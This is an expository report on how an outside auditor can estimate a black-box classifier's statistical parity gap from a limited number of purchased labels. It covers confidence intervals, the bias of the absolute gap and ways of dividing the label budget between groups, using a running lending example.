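# Estimating a Black-Box Classifier's Statistical Parity Gap from a Limited Number of Labels

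## The parity gap, the black box and the cost of a label

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". It meets the fairness standard called statistical parity when it gives two groups of people the favourable decision at the same rate. The statistical parity gap is the difference between the two rates. Anyone who could run the classifier on every case could find the gap by counting. An outside auditor usually has only black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and see outputs but can't see the model's parameters, code or training data. Each output, or label, costs something, so the auditor buys a limited number and estimates the gap from those.

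Laws create part of the demand for such audits. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, cite New York City's Local Law 144, which mandates bias audits of automated decision systems, and the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act. There are also far more models than people to audit them. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, give the example of regulators in Norway who can deal with only a small fraction of companies. If each audit needs fewer queries, the same staff can do more audits.

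### Measuring the gap

Write p1 for the share of group 1 that receives the favourable decision, and p0 for the share of group 0. The gap is

Δ = p1 − p0.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of the applicants in group 1 and 50% of those in group 0. Then Δ = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Group 0 makes up 20% of applicants, so out of 1,000 applications the model approves 480 of the 800 from group 1 and 100 of the 200 from group 0. The regulator's tolerance, τ, is a gap of 0.05 in either direction, and the lender's gap is twice that. The lender would still pass the American four-fifths rule, which compares the rates as a ratio, because 0.50/0.60 is about 0.83. The auditor has not yet seen any decisions, so they know neither approval rate.

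The gap depends on both the model and the applicants. If the lender began to attract different applicants, Δ could change even if the model stayed the same. For the same reason, as Ajarra and Basu note, a large disparity among inputs that rarely occur adds little to the gap. An auditor therefore needs to know something about who applies as well as how the model treats them.

Yan and Zhang keep the sign of Δ, while *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) and *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) use the absolute value |Δ|. A regulator whose tolerance is the same in both directions can decide on |Δ| alone, but |Δ| does not show which group the model favours. Estimates of |Δ| can also mislead. When the two rates are equal, signed estimates fall on both sides of zero and their errors average out, but their absolute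 values can't fall below zero, so on average they show a gap where there is none. It seems safer to estimate Δ with its sign and take the absolute value only when comparing it with τ.

With more than two groups, the usual extension is the largest difference between any two groups' approval rates, which is the highest rate minus the lowest. If the lender had a third group with a rate of 55%, the gap would stay at 0.10. Ten groups make 45 pairs, and the auditor has to estimate all ten rates well enough to tell which pair differs most. In their work on bias probes, Ajarra and Basu leave out the absolute-value bars to preserve the direction of the disparity. But their maximum runs over both orders of every pair, so the result is never negative, and the direction is clear only if the auditor also reports which two groups produced it.

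Statistical parity is also called demographic parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness, according to the survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020). *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives an early formal definition that allows a margin. Under this definition, parity holds up to bias τ if the two groups' distributions over outcomes are within distance τ of each other. With only two possible outcomes, this reduces to |Δ| ≤ τ.

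### What the gap leaves out

The parity gap does not depend on whether the decisions are right. Suppose that 60% of the applicants in each group would repay a loan. A lender could approve 50% of group 1, all of whom would repay, and choose 50% of group 0 by lottery. The parity gap would be zero, but applicants who would repay would have an 83% chance of a loan in group 1 and only a 50% chance in group 0.

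Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make this objection and add that the pattern can arise without malice when the lender has little training data on one group. Dwork and colleagues describe less innocent versions. A firm under audit can interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones. A decision-maker can deliberately pick unqualified members of a group so that their later failures seem to justify discrimination. Parity for a whole group also does not guarantee parity for its subgroups.

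There is an opposite problem too. Suppose that 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 0 would repay, and that the lender's model approves exactly those people. It makes no mistakes at all, and its gap of 0.10 is still twice the tolerance. Hardt and colleagues count this as a serious flaw, and propose a criterion that a perfect predictor always satisfies. They call it equal opportunity, and it compares approval rates only among people whose true outcome is good:

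Pr(approve | group 1, would repay) = Pr(approve | group 0, would repay).

The "true outcome" here is the correct answer for a case, such as whether the applicant in fact repays.

The two criteria can disagree sharply on real data. Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained neural networks to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and compared the results for men and women. On the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark, a network trained under a parity constraint had a parity gap of 0.0043 and an equal-opportunity gap of 0.3233. On census data from California, a more crudely trained network had a parity gap of 0.0817 and an equal-opportunity gap of 0.0011. Under the study's tolerance of 0.05, an auditor who measured only parity would pass the first network and fail the second, while one who measured only equal opportunity would do the opposite.

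So a small Δ is weak evidence that a model treats people fairly, though it can still be useful. The 2020 survey recommends parity where flawed or biased measurement makes the recorded outcomes untrustworthy, and warns that parity misleads where the groups' underlying rates differ. Both conditions can easily occur together. If one group has long had worse loan terms, its recorded defaults may partly reflect those terms, and then it is hard to tell whether a difference in recorded repayment is a reason for unequal approval or a product of it.

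The parity gap Δ doesn't depend on whether the model's decisions are correct, so an auditor can measure it without collecting true outcomes, as Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*. The auditor needs only the model's decisions and each person's group. Measuring equal opportunity requires the true outcomes as well, since the auditor must first identify the people who would repay. In the tutorial's worked example, which also uses an income model, a test for unequal true positive rates (the quantity in equal opportunity) needed about 1.6 times as many samples as a test for parity.

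### Decisions, groups and true outcomes

Nearly all papers on fairness audits describe labels as scarce, but "label" can refer to the model's decision on a case, the person's group, or the true outcome. For the parity gap, the decision is normally the hardest to get, and in this report "label" always means the model's decision on a queried input. A method that needs fewer true outcomes may not help an auditor who is short of decisions.

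In an audit through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another, the auditor pays for the model's decisions. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a typical audit has a budget of 1,000 calls and aims to estimate the disparity to within 0.02. That disparity is a difference between groups in how well the model's scores rank cases, so it isn't Δ. But the auditor's costs arise in the same way, because the auditor already has texts with recorded groups and true outcomes and pays only for the model's outputs.

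In field audits, which observe how a deployed system treats real people, auditors often lack data on group membership instead. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) concerns the algorithms that decide who sees an advertisement. An ad campaign costs only about $50, but the platforms report only aggregate information about recipients. The auditor therefore has to infer demographic attributes using public voter data, with some risk of error.

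When human experts have to annotate the cases, the true outcome is the hardest data to obtain. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, report that an annotator needs 2 to 15 minutes to label one medical image and up to 10 minutes for a hospital discharge summary, often with several clinicians involved. The model's predictions, however, are available for every patient in the validation data. Their method uses statistical prediction to fill in the missing true outcomes. For quantities that don't involve the true outcome, they average over the large set of unannotated patients. One such quantity is the share of a group that receives a positive classification, which is all a parity audit would need.

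True outcomes can be expensive to learn in lending, because a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, consider an auditor who can learn how refused applicants would have behaved only by making the bank grant the loan. In their model, the auditor pays a small fee to collect an applicant's details and a much larger one if the borrower defaults. Estimating Δ involves none of this expense, because a refusal counts towards the approval rate whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

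### What the auditor knows, buys and reports

The auditor begins with an audit pool, a set of inputs whose group membership is known, such as a file of past loan applications with the decisions removed. Yan and Zhang make the idealised assumption that the auditor knows the distribution of inputs exactly, or can draw as many unlabelled examples from each group as necessary. Such an auditor could compute the gap of any fully specified model to any precision, so the only uncertainty is which model the company uses. Pitsiorlas and colleagues work with a fixed, finite pool and state that their verdicts hold only for that pool. An auditor could in principle obtain every label in a finite pool and know its gap exactly, but the gap among the lender's future applicants may differ.

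Some auditors also know, or are willing to assume, the model family, a set of classifiers to which the audited model belongs. Yan and Zhang give the example of all linear classifiers, which score each applicant by a weighted sum of features and approve those above a cut-off. Knowing the family can help because one of the model's decisions may then determine others that the auditor has not obtained. But it is a strong assumption to make about a system that nobody outside the company can inspect, and Ajarra and Basu do not make it in their paper on model updates.

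The auditor has a labelling budget of at most n labels across both groups. Singh and colleagues note that audit data can be expensive because auditors may have to run surveys, buy data or query a costly model service, and because a developer may refuse to share the data it has. Yan and Zhang describe label collection as a sequence of rules. Each rule uses the inputs and labels so far to choose the next input to query, and a final rule computes an estimate from the whole record. Choosing every query at random is the special case in which earlier labels do not affect the next choice.

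The label is a yes or no. Some systems also return a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment. Two groups can have the same average score but different approval rates, because approval depends only on which side of the cut-off each person's score falls. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore treat audits of scores as proxies for the parity gap, not as measurements of it.

### Estimating the gap or testing it

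At the end the auditor can report a number or a verdict. The number is an estimate, Δ̂, with a statement of how far off it may be. The standard form of guarantee is

Pr(|Δ̂ − Δ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where ε is the estimation error that the auditor is prepared to accept and α is the probability that the guarantee fails. With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.05, the lender's auditor would report something between 0.08 and 0.12 in at least 95 audits out of 100. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the chance in this statement comes entirely from the auditor's random choice of queries.

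A verdict indicates only whether |Δ| ≤ τ or |Δ| > τ. Pitsiorlas and colleagues allow a third answer, "inconclusive", for audits that exhaust the budget or the pool without enough evidence either way. Ajarra and Basu divide earlier research into work that verifies whether a property exceeds a threshold and work that estimates its value. They observe that verification requires a valid threshold in advance, which is hard to set without knowing the social context. A regulator who later settles on a different tolerance can still use an estimate.

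A sufficiently precise estimate lets the auditor decide whether the gap exceeds τ. The auditor can safely declare a violation when the low end of the range, Δ̂ − ε, is above τ. In the lender's case, Δ̂ could be as low as 0.10 − ε, which puts the low end at 0.10 − 2ε. This is above 0.05 as long as ε is less than 0.025. In general, ε must be smaller than half the distance between |Δ| and τ. A very crude estimate would be enough to detect a gap of 0.40. A gap of 0.051 would require an ε below 0.0005, even though hardly anyone would care about a gap only 0.001 above the threshold.

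The difficulty of a test thus depends on a distance that the auditor doesn't know beforehand. Das and colleagues handle this by adding a margin to the definition of success. The auditor must recognise a model as fair when its gap is at most τ, and as unfair when its gap exceeds τ by more than the chosen margin. Either answer is acceptable for a gap in between.

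## How the error of random sampling shrinks as the budget grows

The simplest way to estimate the gap is to query the model on random inputs from each group and subtract one observed approval rate from the other. Yan and Zhang treat this method as the baseline that cleverer ways of choosing queries have to beat. It requires no assumption about the model family, and its error is easy to calculate.

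### From single labels to a margin of error

Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. A randomly drawn applicant from group 1 gets a 1 with probability p1, so each label has mean p1 and variance p1 − p1², or p1(1 − p1). The average of n1 independent labels, p̂1, has the same mean but a variance n1 times smaller. The same holds for group 0. The auditor draws the two samples separately, so their errors are independent and the variances add up:

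Var(Δ̂) = p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p0(1 − p0)/n0.

The mean of Δ̂ = p̂1 − p̂0 is Δ, so the estimate is unbiased. Its standard error, the square root of its variance, measures how far a typical estimate falls from Δ. By the central limit theorem, estimates from many repeated audits would be approximately normally distributed around Δ, with about 95% of them within 1.96 standard errors. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that this also holds when the auditor samples from the whole population, so that each group's sample size is random.

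The lender in the example approves 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. If the auditor splits the budget equally, which is not always the best split, n1 and n0 are both n/2. The variance is then (0.24 + 0.25)/(n/2) = 0.98/n, and the 95% margin is about 1.94/√n.

| Labels (n) | Labels per group | Standard error | 95% margin | Interval if the estimate is exactly 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.099 | 0.194 | −0.094 to 0.294 |
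| 400 | 200 | 0.049 | 0.097 | 0.003 to 0.197 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.051 to 0.149 |
| 6,400 | 3,200 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.076 to 0.124 |

Because n appears under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The first 100 labels narrow the range a lot, since before them the gap could have been anything between −1 and 1, but reducing the margin from 0.049 to 0.024 takes another 4,800 labels. A budget of 1,000 calls, which *Audit Me If You Can* treats as typical, would give this auditor a margin of 0.061. To be confident of catching the lender's violation, the auditor needs an error below 0.025, which takes about 6,000 labels. If the gap were 0.051 and the auditor needed an error below 0.0005, it would take about 15 million labels.

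Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor who could see inside the model would need fewer queries. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data to have a wide range of gaps, then trained neural networks to estimate each classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries. Some networks received only the classifier's decisions, while others also received its scores and the values in its internal layers. For moderately large networks, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. They suggest that deeper access helped less because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information. The classifiers had only five input features, and the comparison uses the best of 64 runs for each setting,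 so the exact numbers may not carry over to a real lender, although the explanation doesn't depend on the size of the model.

### A guarantee without the normal approximation

The figure of 1.96 relies on the normal distribution, which describes the estimates exactly only in the limit of an infinite sample. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 works at every sample size. Take a sum of independent terms, where term i can vary only within a range of width wi. The probability that the sum lands ε or more away from its mean is at most

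2 exp(−2ε² / Σwi²).

The estimated gap is such a sum. With an equal split, each approval in group 1 adds 2/n to Δ̂ and each approval in group 0 subtracts 2/n, while a refusal contributes nothing. There are n terms, each with a range of width 2/n, so the sum of the squared widths is n × (2/n)² = 4/n. This gives

Pr(|Δ̂ − Δ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/2).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted failure probability α and solving for n gives

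n = (2/ε²) ln(2/α).

For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this is 800 × 3.69, or about 2,950 labels. The normal approximation gives (1.94/0.05)², or about 1,500, and about 1,540 in the worst case, where both approval rates are 50%. Both counts grow as 1/ε², and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case without assumptions about the model.

A common shortcut is to apply the inequality to each group's rate separately, requiring each to be within ε/2 of the truth with failure probability α/2. This also gives a valid guarantee for the gap, but it takes about 7,000 labels because it allows for both rates being off by the full ε/2 in opposite directions. Ajarra and Basu state the requirement as a minimum number of samples from each group, so a reader has to double their figure before comparing it with a total budget.

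The extra 1,450 or so labels give the auditor a guarantee that holds for any pair of approval rates, without assuming a large sample. This adds little in the lender's case, because the normal approximation is already very accurate with about 750 labels per group and rates near 50%. Under that approximation, the chance of an error above 0.05 with 2,950 labels is about 0.6%, which gives the auditor much more certainty than the 95% they wanted. An auditor who expects a company to contest the result in court might still prefer an argument that doesn't rely on an approximation.

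The difference between the two counts grows as the approval rates approach 0 or 1. Suppose a model approves 5% of one group and 3% of the other. Because the labels then vary much less, the normal approximation requires only about 240 of them for a margin of 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality still requires 2,950 because it does not use the variance. But in a sample of 240, the auditor should expect only about six approvals from one group and three or four from the other, and the normal approximation is least reliable when approvals are this rare.

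### Small samples and extreme rates

The auditor doesn't know p1 and p0, so they put the observed rates into the variance formula instead. This gives an estimated standard error, and the 95% Wald interval is Δ̂ plus or minus 1.96 times that error. Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, the share of repeated audits in which it contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage.

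The Wald interval's coverage is usually slightly below its stated level. Mohammed (2026), in *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval*, shows that with m labels in each group, the estimated variance is on average exactly 1 − 1/m times the true variance, so at 20 labels per group it is 5% too low. Mohammed also computed exact coverage from the probabilities of every possible pair of approval counts. With 20 labels per group and rates between 25% and 75%, average coverage was 93.4%, and no pair of rates reached 95%. With 45 per group and a wider range of rates, average coverage was 94.3% and the lowest was 91.6%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, find that the Wald interval does not generally reach its stated coverage until each group has about 100 observations.

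These shortfalls are modest, but the Wald interval performs much worse when a sample contains no approvals or only approvals. Suppose a model refuses all 100 applicants that the auditor queries, 50 from each group. Both observed rates are zero, so both estimated variances are zero, and the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0. This would imply that the parity gap is exactly zero, with no uncertainty, which 100 labels cannot establish.

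Robert Newcombe's 1998 method avoids this, and it needs no special software. It starts from the Wilson interval for each group's rate, which contains every rate p that satisfies

(p̂ − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m.

The variance here belongs to the candidate rate p, not to the observed rate, so it doesn't vanish when the auditor sees no approvals. With 0 approvals out of 50, the condition reduces to p ≤ 3.84/(50 + 3.84), and the interval runs from 0 to 0.071. Write l and u for the lower and upper ends of each group's Wilson interval. Newcombe's interval for the gap then runs from

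Δ̂ − √((p̂1 − l1)² + (u0 − p̂0)²) to Δ̂ + √((u1 − p̂1)² + (p̂0 − l0)²).

For the model that refused everyone, this gives −0.071 to 0.071. A gap beyond the tolerance of 0.05 is still possible in either direction.

The Agresti–Caffo interval is a still simpler remedy. The auditor adds one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal to each group's sample, then computes the Wald interval. For a single rate, Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, compared methods at every sample size up to 1,000 and found that adding four imaginary observations worked best at 95% confidence. The table below applies these methods to two samples with 50 labels per group.

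| Method | 30 and 25 approvals | No approvals in either group |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.094 to 0.294 | 0 to 0 |
| Agresti–Caffo | −0.094 to 0.287 | −0.053 to 0.053 |
| Newcombe | −0.092 to 0.282 | −0.071 to 0.071 |
| Hoeffding | −0.172 to 0.372 | −0.272 to 0.272 |

For the ordinary lender, the first three methods barely differ, so the choice matters mainly at the extremes. Newcombe's method seems a good default. In Mohammed's calculations, its coverage averaged 94.6% with 20 labels per group and 94.9% with 45, and it came closest to 95% at most pairs of rates. These results are fairly strong support for Newcombe's method because Mohammed was proposing a rival. The rival's coverage rises to 99.9% when both rates are 10% and there are 45 labels per group, and its intervals remain too wide even with a larger sample.

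The coverage of Newcombe's interval can still fall somewhat below 95%. It was 93.2% with 45 labels per group and rates of 90% and 10%. An auditor who needs at least 95% coverage whatever the rates can use an exact interval. Zielinski (2019) constructs one in *A New Exact Confidence Interval for the Difference of Two Binomial Proportions* using only the sample sizes and the observed difference. Exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary, some much more than others. Of those that Fagerland and colleagues compared, the Agresti–Min interval has less excess width than the older alternatives.

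A method with good average coverage can also produce bad intervals. With 20 labels per group and both rates at 5%, Mohammed found that the Wald interval's coverage was 98.8%, higher than required. But in about 13% of such audits, neither sample contains an approval, and the interval collapses to the single point zero. This interval counts as correct only because the true gap is zero, and it would be wrong if the rates were 5% and 6%.

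Very small groups cause the same failure even in a large dataset. Ferrara and colleagues compared subgroups of the Adult income data with everyone else. One subgroup contained only two people, yet its normal interval for the gap ran from −0.204 to −0.192, so two decisions appeared to show discrimination with near certainty. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data, gave the same interval because the two decisions were identical and every resample of them was the same.

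Ferrara and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval whenever there are fewer than 30 approvals or refusals in either of the groups being compared. This method starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible rates before any data, and updates it with the labels. A flat prior gave an interval from −0.190 to 0.488 for the two people, and that width reflects how little the auditor knows. With one of the priors they built from training data, the upper end dropped to 0.014. With two labels, then, the interval depends mostly on the prior, and it is better to collect more labels if the group has more members.

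The same problem arises in testing language models, where a specialised benchmark may have fewer than 100 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that 95% normal intervals for a single success rate covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. This coverage is lower than the figures for gaps might suggest, probably because the simulations included success rates right up to 0 and 1. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

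### Why the absolute gap comes out too large

The upward bias of the absolute gap can be large in a small audit. If a model approves exactly half of each group, Δ̂ has a standard error of 0.05 with 400 labels. The average absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so |Δ̂| averages about 0.04 even though the true gap is zero.

This average is close to the tolerance of 0.05. An auditor who compared the absolute estimate with the tolerance would wrongly fail an equal model in nearly a third of audits. With 1,600 labels, the average falls to 0.02 and the share of false alarms to about 5%. The bias almost disappears when the true gap is large compared with the standard error, because few estimates then have the wrong sign. For the lender with a gap of 0.10, the average absolute estimate at 400 labels is about 0.101.

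Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) prove in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that several common measures of disparity between groups have this upward bias, including the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the groups' rates from their overall mean. With two groups, it equals half the absolute gap, so the proof applies directly to the absolute gap. The bias arises because the absolute value is a convex function, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average.

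Squaring the gap instead makes the bias easy to calculate:

E[Δ̂²] = Δ² + Var(Δ̂).

Lum and colleagues correct the variance between groups by subtracting the estimated sampling variance. With two groups, this amounts to estimating Δ² as Δ̂² minus the estimated variance of Δ̂. If an auditor observes a gap of 0.06 with 400 labels and rates near 50%, the corrected square is 0.0036 − 0.0025 = 0.0011, or a gap of about 0.033. If the observed gap is 0.04, the corrected square is negative, and the usual practice is to report zero.

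The corrected estimate is still biased, because replacing negative results with zero brings back some upward bias and the square root of an unbiased estimate is not unbiased. For two groups, it seems simpler to compute an interval for the signed gap and use it to bound the absolute gap. If the interval for Δ runs from −0.04 to 0.16, then |Δ| is at most 0.16 and may be zero.

That option is less helpful with many groups, where the bias is also much larger. With ten groups that have identical approval rates of 50% and 40 labels each, the total is again 400, but the difference between the highest and lowest observed rates averages about 0.24. A reader who compared this figure with a two-group gap would wrongly conclude that the model treats the ten groups much less equally, when there is no disparity in either case.

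Bootstrapping doesn't remove the bias and may increase it. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups of equal size, with a model that performed equally well for every group. The ordinary 95% bootstrap interval for the variance between groups did not contain the true value, zero, in any of 1,000 repetitions. Subtracting the sampling variance once did not help, because resampling adds noise to that already in the original sample and roughly doubles the variance of each group's rate. With both sources of noise subtracted, the intervals contained the true value more than 99% of the time. When the groups did differ, coverage was 15% without correction, 68% with one correction and 95% with both.

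The observed ratio of approval rates is also generally biased, unlike the signed difference. This matters for tests that use the ratio, such as the four-fifths rule. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) describes sample-size bias in a range of classification metrics and the fairness measures that rely on them. It proposes smoothing small-sample results with prior information from reference groups. This is risky in a parity audit if the reference group is the other group in the comparison, because smoothing would presumably pull the two rates together and make a real gap look smaller.

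### Drawing from a finite pool

So far each draw has been independent of the others, as if the auditor returned every applicant to the pool before choosing the next. They might then query the same applicant twice, and a model that always gives the same answer would return a label that they already have. Drawing without replacement avoids this waste. If group 1 has N1 members in the pool, its term in the variance shrinks by the factor

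(N1 − n1)/(N1 − 1),

and group 0's term shrinks in the same way. The factor is close to 1 when the sample is a small part of the group, and it reaches zero when the auditor has queried everyone.

The lender's file of 1,000 applications contains 800 from group 1 and 200 from group 0. With 100 labels from each group, the factors are 0.88 and 0.50, and the 95% margin is 0.114 instead of 0.137. With 200 from each group, the auditor has queried every member of group 0 and knows its rate exactly, so only group 1 contributes error, and the margin is 0.059 instead of 0.097. Reaching 0.059 by independent draws would take almost 1,100 labels, which is more than the number of applications in the file.

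The benefit of sampling without replacement depends on the fraction of each group that the auditor queries. If the file held a million applications, 400 labels would give a margin of error of 0.097 with or without replacement. For the same reason, auditing a model that decides a million cases a year takes hardly any more labels than auditing one that decides fifty thousand.

The smaller margin applies only to the gap within the pool. For future applicants, the pool is at best a random sample, so the finite-pool factor does not apply. Goyal and colleagues, for example, drew their queries without replacement from a pool of 10,000 inputs but scored the estimates against the gap in a separate sample of the same size. For the lender's future applicants, the margin with 400 labels is still 0.097. Even if the auditor queried all 1,000 applications and knew the gap in the file exactly, that margin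 would be 0.077, because the file contains only 200 people from group 0.

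## Dividing the budget and choosing informative queries

The label budget is often much smaller than the pool, so it matters which inputs get labeled. The auditor has to divide the labels between the groups, and within each group they can look for inputs whose labels will be more useful than those of randomly drawn inputs.

### Proportional, equal and Neyman allocation

The simplest procedure is to draw applicants at random from the whole pool, so that each group's share of the labels roughly matches its share of the applicants. In the lender's case, group 0 then gets only a fifth of the labels, and the variance of the estimated gap is

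0.24/(0.8n) + 0.25/(0.2n) = 1.55/n.

An equal split gives 0.98/n, so proportional sampling needs about 1.6 times as many labels for the same margin. To detect the lender's violation, the auditor would need about 9,500 labels instead of 6,000. The waste grows as the minority gets smaller. If group 0 made up 1% of applicants, proportional sampling would need about 26 times as many labels as an equal split, because nearly all of them would refine a rate the auditor already knew well.

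Jerzy Neyman described the best division in 1934. Let σ = √(p(1 − p)) be the standard deviation of a single label in a group. If the group already has m labels, one more reduces its term in the variance by σ²/(m(m + 1)). As long as one group offers a larger reduction than the other, the auditor should move labels to it. The reductions even out when

n1/n0 = σ1/σ0.

Singh and colleagues recommend this rule for fairness audits. It gives a variance of (σ1 + σ0)²/n, while an equal split gives 2(σ1² + σ0²)/n. Equal allocation therefore needs

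2(σ1² + σ0²)/(σ1 + σ0)²

times as many labels as Neyman allocation. The denominator equals σ1² + σ0² + 2σ1σ0, which is at least σ1² + σ0², so the ratio can never exceed 2. It reaches 2 only if the model approves everyone or no one in one of the groups. With approval rates of 50% and 10% it is 1.06, and for the lender it is 1.0001.

Both groups' rates count equally in the gap, however large the groups are, so the version of Neyman's rule that survey textbooks usually state is wrong for estimating it. That version is for a population average and allocates labels in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation. Using it in the lender's case would put 80% of the labels in group 1 and waste about as many as proportional sampling does.

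### When some answers cost more

A label from one group can cost more than a label from the other, for instance when the auditor has to buy records of a small minority. The auditor should then compare how much labels from each group reduce the variance per unit of money. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) give the resulting rule for surveys in *TS-Neyman*. Applied to the gap, the rule makes the number of labels from each group proportional to σ/√c, where c is the cost of one label. If labels from group 0 cost four times as much, the lender's auditor should buy about twice as many from group 1. This saves about 9% of the money compared with buying equal numbers at the same precision, so the adjustment is hardly worth making unless the costs differ greatly.

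In the lending audits of Das and colleagues, the cost also depends on the answer, since learning a refused applicant's true outcome costs most if they default. Unlike a parity auditor, Das and colleagues need these outcomes because they mainly study equalised odds, which compares the groups' approval rates separately among people who would repay and people who would default.

The RS-Audit algorithm samples one group at a time and ignores everyone else. Buying the true outcome of every refused applicant until each group has enough cases of each kind could waste purchases, because group 1 accounts for 320 of the 420 refusals in the lender's file. While the auditor waits for more cases from group 0, about three-quarters of the purchases would go to a group that may already have enough. Das and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a correct verdict with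 substantially fewer purchased outcomes than RS-Audit. In their experiments on the Adult income data and data on law school students, their algorithms cut the cost of an audit by around 50%.

A second algorithm, Exp-Audit, assumes that the features of repayers and defaulters follow clearly different distributions of a known type. The auditor learns these distributions from the approved applicants and a few purchased outcomes, then uses predicted outcomes for everyone else. The auditor no longer has to buy more of the expensive outcomes to reach a finer verdict. However, even in simulations built to satisfy the assumptions, Exp-Audit underestimated the disparity by about 0.05. That error would equal the lender's whole tolerance, so the method looks risky for close cases.

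### Learning the variances during the audit

Neyman allocation requires standard deviations that the auditor doesn't have. An auditor who knew them could almost work out the approval rates, so *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) treats the method as an unattainable benchmark. Singh and colleagues suggest approximating the standard deviations from the model's training data, earlier audits or a small pilot study.

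A pilot sample can bias the estimate. Suppose a model approves 5% of a group and the auditor begins with ten labels from that group. There is a 60% chance that all ten are refusals. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the rule gives the group no more labels, and the auditor reports a rate of 0%. If the pilot does contain an approval, the group gets more labels and the estimate moves towards 5%. Over many such audits, the reported rate would average a little over 2%.

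Singh and colleagues warn of this bias and recommend pooling the estimates from the pilot and the main study. For pooling to work, the auditor should fix the weights in advance and give every group some labels in the main study. The main study is then a fresh random sample regardless of the pilot's results.

TS-Neyman, the method of Morikawa and colleagues, adjusts the division after every label. The auditor starts with at least two labels from each group and keeps a probability distribution over each group's σ². At each step, they draw one value from each distribution, use it to calculate the reduction σ²/(m(m + 1)), query the group with the largest result, and update that group's distribution. A group with few labels has a wide distribution, so it will eventually produce a large draw and receive another label, even if its first labels were all the same. This is a form of Thompson sampling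 (the "TS" in the name), which bases each choice on a random draw from current beliefs.

Morikawa and colleagues prove that the division converges to Neyman's, and that in large samples the estimate is as precise as if the auditor had known the standard deviations. They compared the method with simpler ones by estimating a classifier's overall error rate across five strata, or subsets of the pool, with budgets from 100 to 2,000 labels. The table shows each method's mean squared error divided by that of an auditor who knows the standard deviations. A value of 1.4 means the method needs roughly 40% more labels than that auditor to reach the same error.

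| Method | Simulated errors (rates from 2% to 35%) | Real online comments |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99 to 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.08 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36 to 1.49 | 1.01 to 1.21 |
| Pilot, then Neyman with the estimated values | 3.8 to 37.9 | 1.3 to 15.7 |
| Always query where the estimated reduction is largest | 4.7 to 78.8 | 1.8 to 33.6 |

The last two methods rely on the early estimates and do far worse than making no attempt to optimise. On the comments data, with 2,000 labels, the ideal allocation put 703 in the fifth of the pool where the classifier was least confident. TS-Neyman put 695 there, and the method in the last row put 1,506.

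An auditor comparing two groups has much less to gain from TS-Neyman than these results suggest. The simulated strata ranged from 1,000 to 50,000 members and the target was an overall average, so equal allocation put many labels into strata that barely affected the answer. To use the method for the gap, the auditor must treat the groups as equally large, which makes equal allocation nearly optimal unless one group's rate is extreme. When de Vos and colleagues gave the Neyman method the true standard deviations on three datasets, it reduced the average error by less than 0.001 compared with equal allocation. For an ordinary two-group audit, it seems sensible to split the labels equally and keep adaptive methods for audits with many strata.

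### Sharing labels between audits

An auditor who has to check several protected attributes can use each label more than once. De Vos and colleagues simulated teams in which each member estimates a model's gap for a different attribute, such as gender or marital status. Sharing queries and answers gives every member a larger sample. With two members, sharing cut the average error by 17.4% to 24.6% on census, credit and criminal-justice data.

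Doubling a random sample would normally cut the error by 29%. The reduction here is smaller because each member splits only their own labels equally between the two groups, while their colleague's labels are distributed in proportion to the groups' sizes. With the lender's group sizes of 80% and 20%, the variance formula of de Vos and colleagues gives a reduction of about 26%.

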